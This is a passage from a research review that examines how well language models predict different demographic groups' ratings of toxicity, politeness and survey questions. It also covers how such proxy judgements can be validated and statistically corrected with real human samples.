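Amin and colleagues compared language models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, this training cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. A model's low variance, which is much of its advantage over a single person, may therefore come with some added bias.

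### One model against several people

Amin and colleagues used the 120 comments that women and men had rated for Duan and colleagues. They also recruited 97 non-binary Americans, some to rate the comments and others to predict non-binary people's ratings. They asked models from several families to predict the same percentages as the human predictors. The models saw definitions of toxicity but none of the ratings.

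A single estimate from any of three GPT models was more accurate than one person's prediction, even if that person belonged to the target group. This held for women's, men's and non-binary people's ratings. The models' estimates had both less bias and less variance. For women's ratings, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

Models varied enough that some predicted better than people and others did not, and some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other families. Asking the same model repeatedly helped little because it gave nearly the same answer each time. Averaging the predictions of similar-sized models from different families helped modestly, but the average was often still worse than the best single model.

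The comparison with one person is more trustworthy than the comparison with a crowd of human predictors. For each comment, only about eight women, eight men, and three or four non-binary people predicted their own group's ratings, so a simulated crowd of ten includes some people more than once. The simulation also draws each prediction independently, so it can't measure the shared error in the formula. Any mistake that most predictors make shows up as bias instead.

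### Narrower and rarer groups

Amin and colleagues studied where models fail using DICES, a dataset in which more than 100 people rated the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. DICES has no human predictions of another group's ratings, so it shows how models' errors vary between groups but not whether people would predict the ratings better.

All 16 models tested made larger errors as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. Errors also tended to be larger for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with White ones. But several models predicted Generation Z men with no education beyond high school more accurately than Generation Z as a whole, perhaps because the models' training data include a lot of text by or about such men.

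Some of the increase may come from sampling error, because narrower groups have fewer raters and their measured shares are less reliable. If half of a group consider a reply unsafe, a share measured from 100 raters has an expected squared error of 0.0025, and a share measured from ten has 0.025. A model that predicted the true share exactly would therefore have ten times the expected squared error on the smaller sample. Sampling error can't be the whole explanation, though, because some models' errors fell as the Generation Z groups got smaller.

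### Reasoning can make predictions worse

Many models can write out their reasoning before answering, which usually helps with mathematics and programming. Amin and colleagues found that doing so could increase bias when a model predicted a group's ratings.

Qwen3 32B predicted that 42 per cent of non-binary people would find a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, but 89 per cent did. Its reasoning included the points that the comment was aimed at men and that non-binary people are not men. The model had started to assess whether the comment met a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would call it toxic, which Amin and colleagues call "criterion drift".

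The drift can make a model more or less accurate, depending on what it predicts without reasoning. On average, non-binary raters found 63 per cent of the comments toxic. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B predicted 79 per cent on average and Qwen3 32B predicted 61 per cent. Reasoning lowered both models' predictions, which made the smaller model more accurate and the larger one less accurate. The explanation rests on an informal reading of the models' reasoning for one group and one task, so it may not hold elsewhere.

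### Telling two groups apart

A model could predict women's ratings well just by identifying the comments that nearly everyone finds toxic, so Amin and colleagues also tested difference accuracy, mainly by correlation.

For women and men, people who predicted their own group's ratings achieved a correlation of 0.27, and those who predicted the other sex's ratings achieved 0.35. The best of 19 models, GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning, reached 0.34. None of the differences between people and the better models was statistically significant. For 65 per cent of comments, people who predicted their own group's ratings were right about which sex would object more, compared with about half for guessing.

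People did better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people differ. People's correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. Only GPT-5.1 with less reasoning came close.

Nobody could predict where women and non-binary people differ. Amin and colleagues say the two groups largely agree, since the differences between their ratings had a standard deviation of only about 3 points. That figure is hard to believe because only about 15 non-binary people rated each comment. One person's answer moves the share by almost 7 points, so chance alone should produce a larger spread. The same noise lowers the correlations for men and non-binary people, whoever makes the predictions.

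### Whose ratings a model matches without a persona

Other researchers have asked models to rate text as a member of a group would, instead of predicting a percentage. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite work emails are and how intimate tweets are. It compared the probabilities a model gave to each point on a five-point scale with the distribution of the group's answers. The score is 1 minus a quarter of the Wasserstein distance between the two, so a perfect match scores 1.

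At first, the models had no persona. They matched White raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions, or about 0.36 and 0.19 of a step on the scale. The models also matched college-educated raters best, and matched men and women about equally well. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-trained models were closest to the youngest.

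Part of the racial gap arises because Black raters judged fewer of the texts, which makes their measured answers noisier. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalised the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but most of the models still matched White raters best. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, found the same pattern in nine models, including GPT-4. A developer who asks a model for labels without naming a group therefore gets labels closer to some people's views than to others'.

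### What adding a persona does

Occhipinti and colleagues tried telling models whose view to take by giving them a profile of one or two of the rater's characteristics, such as race and gender. This improved 10 of the 11 base models. But of the 12 instruction-trained models, the kind most people use, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

Adding the matching profile hurt predictions of offensiveness ratings the most. On average, it lowered the instruction-trained models' scores by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for Asian raters, 0.035 for women, and 0.087 for Black women.

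A model's score can fall when it is told to answer as a member of a group, even if it adjusts its ratings in the right direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in this dataset give the average comment about 0.22 for offensiveness, and Black raters give about 0.05 more. Suppose a model starts at 0.35, which is too high for both raters overall and Black raters, and moves to 0.43 when told to answer as a Black rater. It correctly raises its rating but ends up further from Black raters' answers. For politeness, the models rated emails as less polite than people did, and most profiles raised their ratings, which improved the scores whether or not the group gave higher ratings.

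Comparing two personas with each other removes this shared shift. The table makes this comparison for the instruction-trained models, using the averages that Occhipinti and colleagues report. The figures are points out of 100.

| Groups compared | Offensiveness: real | Offensiveness: models | Politeness: real | Politeness: models | Intimacy: real | Intimacy: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
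| Black minus White | +7.0 | +10.6 | +2.9 | −4.8 | +4.3 | +4.7 |
| Asian minus White | +1.5 | +3.6 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −3.0 | +1.8 |
| Women minus men | −0.3 | +4.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | +2.9 | +1.4 |

The models got the direction right in six of the nine comparisons, which could easily be luck. They correctly predicted that Black raters find comments more offensive than White raters do, but exaggerated the difference by about half, as people did with the difference between liberals and conservatives. They also predicted that women would be more offended than men, but the two groups' ratings were almost identical.

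Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile pushes the model towards a stereotype. The result for women fits that conclusion well, but the predicted difference between Black and White raters' offensiveness ratings looks more like a real difference predicted at the wrong size.

### Training on the raters' own answers

If models lack information about groups, training them on raters' answers might help. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number for the rater.

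When the model predicted how raters it had already seen would judge new texts, demographic information helped somewhat, but ID numbers helped much more. Adding demographic information to the ID numbers made no real difference. When the model predicted the ratings of people it had never seen, demographic information barely improved its predictions.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that demographic information had mainly helped with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so the model had mostly learned about individuals. For example, if only one 62-year-old Asian man with a graduate degree took part, that description would identify him just as an ID number would.

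This doesn't show that groups have the same preferences, because knowing about a 10-point difference between groups can improve predictions of individuals' answers by only 5 points. If 45 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another find a comment toxic, someone who knows both figures can predict individuals' answers correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who knows only that opinion is evenly divided overall.

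Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, had more success with a model whose parts can specialise in different demographic groups. On ratings of more than 100,000 social media comments, it beat five other methods, including Orlikowski and colleagues', for every demographic group. Its advantage was smaller on tasks where raters' demographics did little to predict their answers. But the model was also given each rater's identity, and in four of the five datasets at least 85 per cent of the raters appeared in both training and testing, so some of its success probably came from learning how individual raters answer.

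### Why the studies reach different answers

Part of the explanation is that the researchers gave models different tasks. Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Occhipinti and colleagues had the model answer as a member of the group. Amin and colleagues suggest that role-play is harder because the model has to reproduce the whole spread of opinion, not just the average. They cite a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues in which models described a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduced them through role-play. Chen and colleagues similarly got much better estimates of survey averages by asking models for probabilities.

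The researchers also scored the answers differently. A model that predicts 60 per cent for a comment that 60 per cent of women find toxic has no error in Amin and colleagues' test, but it could predict individual women's labels correctly only 60 per cent of the time. Occhipinti and colleagues meant to measure groups, but each text had only about six ratings, so a minority group's answers to a text often came from one or two people. Amin and colleagues had more than 50 ratings per comment from each sex.

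Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, directly tested how prompt wording affects hate speech judgments. They told three fairly small open models to adopt an identity and either judge a comment themselves or predict another group's verdict on it. One prompt told the model that it was a man and asked whether women would consider the comment hate speech. They then compared both kinds of answer with the other group's majority verdict.

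Asking for a prediction helped only one model, Llama 3.1. With a woman persona, its agreement with real men's verdicts rose from a kappa of 0.03 to 0.43. With a White persona, its agreement with real Black raters' verdicts rose from 0.17 to 0.47. Agreement for the other two models, Nemo and Qwen 3, stayed close to zero with either prompt in most comparisons.

Even for Llama, the new wording may mostly have corrected errors that the role-play caused. Women's views needn't match men's, but real women and men agreed at 0.65, so 0.03 is far too low. With no persona, Llama's labels agreed with people's at 0.50 to 0.73, though on a smaller set of comments.

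Llama's predictions for women and for men also agreed at 0.86, much more than women's and men's actual ratings did. Piot and Parapar warn that this may mean the model is understating real differences.

The study by Sun and colleagues also suggests that wording is only part of the explanation. They asked models how offensive "a White person", an Asian person or a Black person would find a text, and compared the answers with that group's average rating. Their question was close to the one Amin and colleagues asked, but naming the group did not reliably help. It improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black raters would find comments, made no difference to GPT-4's, and made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings. These are old models, and they had to answer in whole numbers, which can hide small differences between groups.

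A bigger reason for the different conclusions is that the studies use different baselines. Amin and colleagues compare models with people, while most of the others compare a model's predictions with and without information about the group. A model can easily beat people at predicting women's ratings even if specifying that the raters are women barely improves its predictions.

The results are fairly consistent. A model can predict a group's ratings well without predicting where groups differ, like the proxy who copied group A's figures in the example of the four draft replies. Among Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-trained models, larger ones matched raters' answers much better, but across all the models, size was unrelated to how much a persona helped. Even the best model in Amin and colleagues' tests reached a correlation of only 0.34 for differences between women and men.

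The critical studies by Sun and colleagues, Occhipinti and colleagues, and Orlikowski and colleagues are not fully independent, because they all used the same ratings of Reddit comments and emails. Anything unusual about those raters would affect all three.

### Choosing between model outputs

Few studies from 2026 test how well models predict people's preferences between model outputs. The most informative is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a model and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated 497 of these people, using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of what they wanted from AI. In one version of the test it ranked the real person's conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations and ranked those.

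GPT-4o's overall rankings looked very accurate. Its strength of preference for each model correlated with the human figures at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. But there were only four models to compare, and in the first version GPT-4o put the top two in the wrong order.

GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It named the person's favourite 40 per cent of the time when it read their conversations and 32 per cent when it held its own conversations, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The model that people ranked first was also the one they rated highest 69 per cent of the time, which gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. Kirk and colleagues' odds ratios imply that the most popular model was the favourite in about a third of trials, so always naming that model would have done about as well as GPT-4o did with its own conversations.

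The order in which the models were listed may explain much of the contrast. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in the list best 45 per cent of the time and the last one only 7 per cent, whereas people only slightly favoured the last. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order for every trial, so this bias mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking but still made many individual predictions wrong. A developer who always listed the new model first would get a badly misleading result.

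These comparisons cover either all participants together or one person at a time, so they don't show whether GPT-4o could predict what people in one country or age group prefer. Two other 2026 projects also focus on individuals. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) predicts a person's choice between two outputs from their earlier choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses ratings that Kirk and colleagues' participants and others gave in 2023 to test whether information about a person helps predict which responses they reward. A developer who wants a model to predict which of two answers a particular group would choose still has to rely mainly on evidence about toxic comments.

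## How can proxy judgements be checked and corrected?

Researchers can measure a proxy's errors and remove its average error by asking a small random sample of the target group directly. With a good proxy, this can roughly halve the number of people they need to ask. But in a large Korean test, once researchers had several hundred real answers, those answers alone gave better estimates than the corrected proxy. If nobody can sample the group, indirect tests can show that a proxy is bad, but passing them doesn't prove that it is accurate.

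### A validation procedure

1. Write down the decision and what would change it. In the example of the four draft replies to a customer's complaint, a developer deciding whether group B needs a different assistant from group A should settle beforehand how large a difference between them would justify the expense.
2. Draw a fresh random sample of the target group, large enough to detect a difference that matters. With 100 people from each group, the estimated difference on reply one has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the developer could easily miss the true difference of 10 (80 per cent approval in A, 70 in B). With 400 from each, the margin is about 6. Volunteers and people who are easy to reach may differ from the rest of the group, and none of the corrections below removes that error.
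3. Keep the sample's answers from the proxy, which rules out published surveys that a language model may remember. Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *PERSEVAL*, also kept the people who supplied a model's training labels separate from the people whose answers tested it, and normally let no text appear in both sets. For the same reason, answers that a researcher has used to correct a proxy can't also show how accurate the corrected version is.
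4. Score each subgroup separately. If a proxy is off by 5 points for nine tenths of a group and by 40 points for the rest, its average error is only 8.5 points.
5. Compare the proxy with the noise ceiling and with simple baselines, such as the general population's average, the answers of the nearest surveyed group, and an ordinary statistical model. A proxy that does worse than the population's average is worse than knowing nothing specific about the group.
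6. Test difference accuracy, then make the decision twice, once with the proxy's figures and once with the sample's. The proxy who copies A would pass this last check if the developer only had to choose a reply, because its favourite ties for first in B, but not if the developer had to decide whether B needs its own assistant.

### How models compare with simple baselines

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three language models predict answers to a survey of Taiwanese voters taken after the 2024 election. For each of about 600 respondents, the models saw five demographic facts and 28 answers, then predicted 14 other answers.

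| Predictor | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% |
| Regression using demographics only | 47.0% |
| Worst language model (Gemma 3 27B) | 47.6% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5 27B) | 52.1% |
| Random forest using the same facts and answers | 58.3% |

An accuracy of 52 per cent is hard to interpret without comparing it with the first and last rows. The best language model was 5.5 points more accurate than always choosing the most common answer, a little under half the random forest's improvement. The random forest was trained on answers from about 960 other respondents, while the language models had seen no other individual's answers.

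However, the prompts also told the models how the whole population had answered each question, which is the information behind the first row. This information isn't available for a group that hasn't been surveyed, so the models would probably do worse with such a group.

The gap between the models and the random forest also varied a lot between questions. On which party would best improve welfare, the three models averaged 67 per cent and the random forest 66. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the models averaged 23 per cent and the random forest 56. Ku and colleagues had no estimate of how consistently voters answer the same question twice, so the noise ceiling is unknown. The random forest might be near the limit if voters would repeat only 65 per cent of their answers, but both kinds of predictor could improve a lot if voters would repeat 85 per cent.

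*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) found that two language models did worse than the simplest baseline at matching a national survey. Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a model developed in Korea, each answered as about 8,000 invented Koreans. They answered eight yes-or-no questions about digital services, such as whether the person had used generative AI. Kim and Cho compared these answers with the survey results in 14 groups defined by sex and age.

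Gemini's estimates for these groups were off by 18.3 points on average and EXAONE's by 15.1. Gemini, for example, underestimated the share of people in their 60s who stream video by 64 points. Assuming no differences between groups and using the national average for each would have been more accurate, with an error of 11.6 points.

The previous year's survey was more accurate still. On the six questions that appeared in both surveys, its figures were off by 3.7 points, compared with more than 13 for either model. A researcher who reported only correlations would have missed these errors, because the models' national figures correlated with the newer survey's at 0.81 and 0.91 across the eight questions.

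### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model is as good as a human rater. A developer who wants to replace human raters with a model may care more about this than about the model's accuracy.

1. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
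2. The developer leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining raters. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. The model beats that person if its share of successes is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
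4. The developer repeats this for every rater and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance lets a model pass while being somewhat worse than a person. If an expert succeeds on 85 per cent of items, a model that succeeds on 75 per cent can still win, because it only has to exceed 65 per cent by more than chance would explain.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. None passed on the tenth, the only dataset in which raters compared two models' conversations with a user, which is the task closest to preference data. The six models tested are now old, so newer ones might pass.

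The test can't reveal errors about a group that is missing from the human panel. If every rater belongs to group A, a model that copies A's ratings perfectly will pass, however badly it predicts group B's.

Adding one member of B to the panel doesn't solve this. Suppose the panel has three raters from A and one from B. On a fifth of the comments, A's raters all say "toxic" and B's rater says "harmless", and on the rest everyone agrees. The model always gives the same label as A's raters. When the developer leaves out B's rater, the model matches all three remaining raters on every comment, so it wins easily. When the developer leaves out one of A's raters, the model ties with that rater on every comment, which counts as a win because of ε. The model beats all four raters even though it is wrong about B on every comment where the groups differ.

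Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model by this test always gives the panel's majority answer. They suggest changes for subjective tasks, including ways to give minority opinions more weight.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model can stand in for a human rater. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement falls. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about a tenth. The same people don't have to rate every item, so the test suits the large, scattered datasets that developers usually have. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, a model passed in 35 per cent of cases with a standard prompt and in 47 per cent with the best prompt for each.

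On DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations that Amin and colleagues also used, four models passed the test when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they ran it separately in 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. If a model fails for a group, the pooled result is no evidence that it can stand in for that group. The failure doesn't prove that the model misjudges the group, because a model can also fail when the results are too uncertain. The test requires at least three ratings per item from a group's members, so a developer can't run it for a group that is missing from the data.

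Passing the test also means little when the human raters hardly agree with one another. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

### Correcting the average

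Prediction-powered inference combines a proxy's predictions on many items with real answers on a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it. Suppose a proxy has predicted answers for N items, and members of the target group have answered n other items drawn at random from the same source. If f is the proxy's prediction for an item and Y is the real answer, then

corrected estimate = average of f over the N items + average of (Y − f) over the n items.

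Suppose the proxy predicts that group B would approve of 62 per cent of 10,000 replies. On another 200 replies that group B has judged, the proxy predicts 60 per cent approval, but the real figure is 51 per cent. The proxy is 9 points too high on those 200, so subtracting 9 from 62 gives a corrected estimate of 53 per cent for the 10,000.

The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy is, because the second average estimates the proxy's error and removes it. The quality of the proxy affects only the variance, which is

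Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n.

The first part is tiny when N is large. The second depends on the residual variance, Var(Y − f), which measures how much the proxy's errors vary from item to item. Without a proxy, the variance would be Var(Y) / n, so the proxy helps if its errors vary less than the answers. The formula changes slightly when the answered items come from the same fixed list as the others. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers that case, in which choosing one item makes every other item a little less likely to be chosen. The change is negligible if n is a small part of N.

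Suppose half of B's answers are approvals, so Var(Y) is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer wants a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The table shows how many real answers the developer needs when N is 10,000.

| Proxy | Var(f) | Var(Y − f) | Real answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 400 |
| Halves the residual variance | 0.125 | 0.125 | 204 |
| Gives every item the same prediction | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
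| Gives predictions unrelated to the answers | 0.05 | 0.30 | 484 |

The proxy in the second row nearly halves the number of people the developer has to ask. The one in the third row doesn't reduce that number, and the one in the last row makes things worse by adding its own noise.

A developer can avoid that loss by multiplying the predictions by a weight, and can estimate the best weight from the real answers. A useless proxy gets a weight near zero. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that the unweighted method is generally less precise than it could be, because models almost never capture the true average answer for each kind of item. With the best weight and a large N, the share of real answers saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the predictions and individual answers, so saving half requires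 a correlation of about 0.71.

Few of the proxies in earlier studies come close to that. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, the answers Gemini gave when assigned personas had a correlation of 0.28 with real people's answers, enough to save about 8 per cent of the interviews. The regression on the same attributes reached 0.44, which would save about 19 per cent.

Even a perfect proxy can't save many answers when opinion within the group is divided. In the example of the four draft replies, B splits 70 to 30 one way or the other on every reply. A proxy who knew all four of B's approval rates would still leave a residual variance of 0.21, so they would save only 16 per cent of the answers. The proxy who copies A would save about 12 per cent. The rival who is 15 points too high on every reply would save as much as the perfect proxy, because the correction removes an error that is the same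 on every item.

This method corrects an average over many items, so it can estimate what share of a chatbot's replies B would approve of, but not which ones. Duan and colleagues' algorithm corrects estimates for individual comments, but it requires a direct judgement on each one. A developer who wants to compare A with B would have to correct each group's average using answers from that group's members, then subtract one corrected average from the other.

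### Asking more people from the groups the model misjudges

If the calibration sample is drawn at random from everyone, a small group may contribute only a few answers. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) introduces Perspective-Driven Inference, which aims to collect more answers where the language model is likely to be wrong.

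The language model first rates every text. The researchers then collect some human ratings at random and train a second, simpler model to predict the language model's squared error from the rater's age, gender, race and education. For the next batch, they give raters a higher chance of selection where the predicted error is larger, then retrain and repeat until the budget runs out. They weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a rating that was twice as likely to be collected counts half as much and the extra raters don't distort the averages. Each group gets its own corrected estimate.

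Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on the emails and Reddit comments that several earlier studies had used. They had 1,000 ratings of each and gave the method 200. They treated the average of all 1,000 ratings, calculated separately for each group, as the truth. The table gives the errors for GPT-5.2 in percentage points, averaged over 20 trials.

| Method | Politeness, all ages | Politeness, over-50s | Offensiveness, all ages | Offensiveness, over-50s |
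|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples, uncorrected | 7.5 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Correction with randomly chosen ratings | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

For offensiveness, most of the improvement came from making any correction to the model. Choosing the raters adaptively helped people aged 50 and over a little, but made the average across age groups worse. The error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 points to 7.3 for offensiveness. Mehrotra and colleagues say the method is meant to help particular groups and isn't better overall.

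The gains are small partly because the method shifted few ratings between groups. Out of 200 politeness ratings, it collected about 12 from people aged 50 and over, compared with 9 under random selection. It also doesn't always favour small groups. For offensiveness, it collected 6.8 ratings from Black raters, compared with 9.0 under random selection. Because squared error includes ordinary disagreement between people, the method can also use ratings on a group that the model predicts well on average but whose members disagree with one another.

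A developer who already knows which group matters could reserve 70 of the 200 ratings for it. Mehrotra and colleagues did not compare their method with a fixed quota like this. Their method seems more useful when there are many groups and nobody knows which ones the model misjudges.

### When the real answers are better on their own

The real answers used to correct a proxy are also an ordinary survey sample. A fair test should therefore compare the corrected proxy's estimates with those a statistician could make from that sample alone.

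Kim and Cho set aside 70 per cent of their Korean respondents for testing and used calibration samples of up to 30 per cent to correct the synthetic panel. For each question, they estimated the panel's error as a function of age and subtracted it. They chose the shape of the correction, such as a straight line or a curve, using only the calibration sample, so that the test respondents did not influence the choice.

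The table shows the average error, in points, across the 14 groups. The fourth column uses each group's own real answers. The last column also uses only real answers, but pulls each group's figure towards a pattern fitted across ages and sexes, which helps when a group has few respondents.

| Real respondents | Corrected Gemini | Corrected EXAONE | Real answers only | Real answers only, smoothed |
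|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 80 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| about 250 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| about 430 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| about 860 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 2,598 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

With 2,598 respondents, the correction removed about 70 per cent of the panel's original error, but the same respondents gave a more accurate estimate without the panel. With only 430 respondents, smoothing the real answers was already better than correcting Gemini, and with 860 it was better than correcting EXAONE.

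The corrected panel stops improving because the correction assumes that errors vary smoothly with age. Where they don't, some bias remains however many people answer. An estimate from the real answers alone keeps getting more accurate as the sample grows.

With only 80 respondents, the panel did improve on the smoothed real answers, by 1.4 points for Gemini and 2.3 for EXAONE. Gemini's advantage varied so much between random samples that it might not be real. But a panel of 8,000 personas cost only about $25, so someone with a tiny sample and no older survey has little to lose by trying one. Kim and Cho's results cover one country and one subject where habits change quickly, and a panel might do better on more stable opinions.

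### Groups that cannot be sampled

Some groups can't provide a calibration sample, so a proxy for them can only be tested on other people. A two-year-old can choose between two toys but can't say what rules on screen time he would want, and people who will be born in 2070 can't answer any questions yet.

One such test is to hide the answers of a group that researchers can reach, predict them from the other groups, and compare. Kim and Cho did this with each of their 14 groups in turn. The corrected panels had errors of 6.2 points (Gemini) and 5.7 points (EXAONE) for the hidden groups, compared with 8.6 for a regression fitted to the other groups' real answers. This is the synthetic panel's best result in their study, and it applies where a proxy is most needed, when a group's own answers are missing.

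The result was weaker when Kim and Cho excluded the teenagers. EXAONE still beat the regression (4.8 points against 6.1), but Gemini did not (6.7 against 6.2). Most of the hidden age groups also had neighbours on both sides. Predicting people in their 40s from those in their 30s and 50s is easier than predicting the youngest or oldest group, which has neighbours on only one side. Very young children are always the harder case because there is no younger group to predict from.

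Using the nearest reachable group to check proxy judgements can also understate the error for the target population, as Kim and Cho's results for teenagers show. The survey's teenagers were aged 10 to 19, but the youngest personas were 19. Gemini's error was 22.7 points for all the teenagers and 12.6 points for the 75 real respondents who were exactly 19, so much of the apparent error came from comparing 19-year-old personas with younger teenagers. If the survey had included no younger respondents, Kim and Cho could have seen only the smaller figure and might have taken it as the error for all teenagers.

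A better test for young children would check how the proxy's errors change as the target gets younger. The Korean survey interviews people from the age of six, so a researcher could test a proxy on 12-year-olds, nine-year-olds and six-year-olds. If the errors grow steadily as age falls, they are probably larger still at three. If they stay small, that would be some evidence that the proxy works for children just under six, but little evidence about infants, who may not have the kind of preferences the survey measures.

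Methods for predicting the preferences of future people can be tested on past periods. A researcher could give a proxy only what people knew in 1990, have it predict the answers of young adults in 2020, and compare the results with surveys from 2020. The baseline is a prediction that answers stay the same as in 1990. If a proxy can't beat this baseline over past periods, there is no good reason to trust its predictions about people in 2070.

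This test is hard to run on language models because their training data usually includes text from after the date in question. In Kim and Cho's study, the models' estimates of generative AI use were 26 and 23 points too high for 2024, but only 7 and 5 points too high for 2025. The estimates may have reflected a later year than the one in the survey, although the study couldn't establish why. A model asked to predict 2020 from the viewpoint of 1990 could look accurate just because its training data covers 2020. A fair test would need a model trained only on older text.

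Corrections may not last either. Kim and Cho learned a correction from the 2024 survey and applied it to a new panel representing 2025. It reduced the error from 20.2 to 12.0 points for Gemini and from 17.3 to 13.1 for EXAONE, but reusing the 2024 survey figures unchanged would have given an error of 6.7. Some of the 2024 figures were also badly out of date. For example, the share of Koreans who had used generative AI rose from 14 to 32 per cent in one year.

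Good results on past cohorts would show that a proxy can predict preferences through the kinds of change that happened then, but the next change may be different. There are also few independent cases to learn from, because a century of surveys contains only four separate 25-year periods and many questions aren't asked for that long. The 2023 Korean survey had no question about generative AI, so there was no earlier figure to start from.

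When researchers can survey only part of a population, they can still calculate the range in which overall support for a policy must lie. Suppose they can survey 70 per cent of a population, and 60 per cent of those people support the policy. Support among the rest could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so overall support is between 42 and 72 per cent. If the decision would be the same anywhere in that range, it doesn't depend on a proxy judgement. If researchers can't reach anyone in a group, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, and any narrower estimate depends on the assumption that the group's members resemble people who have already answered.
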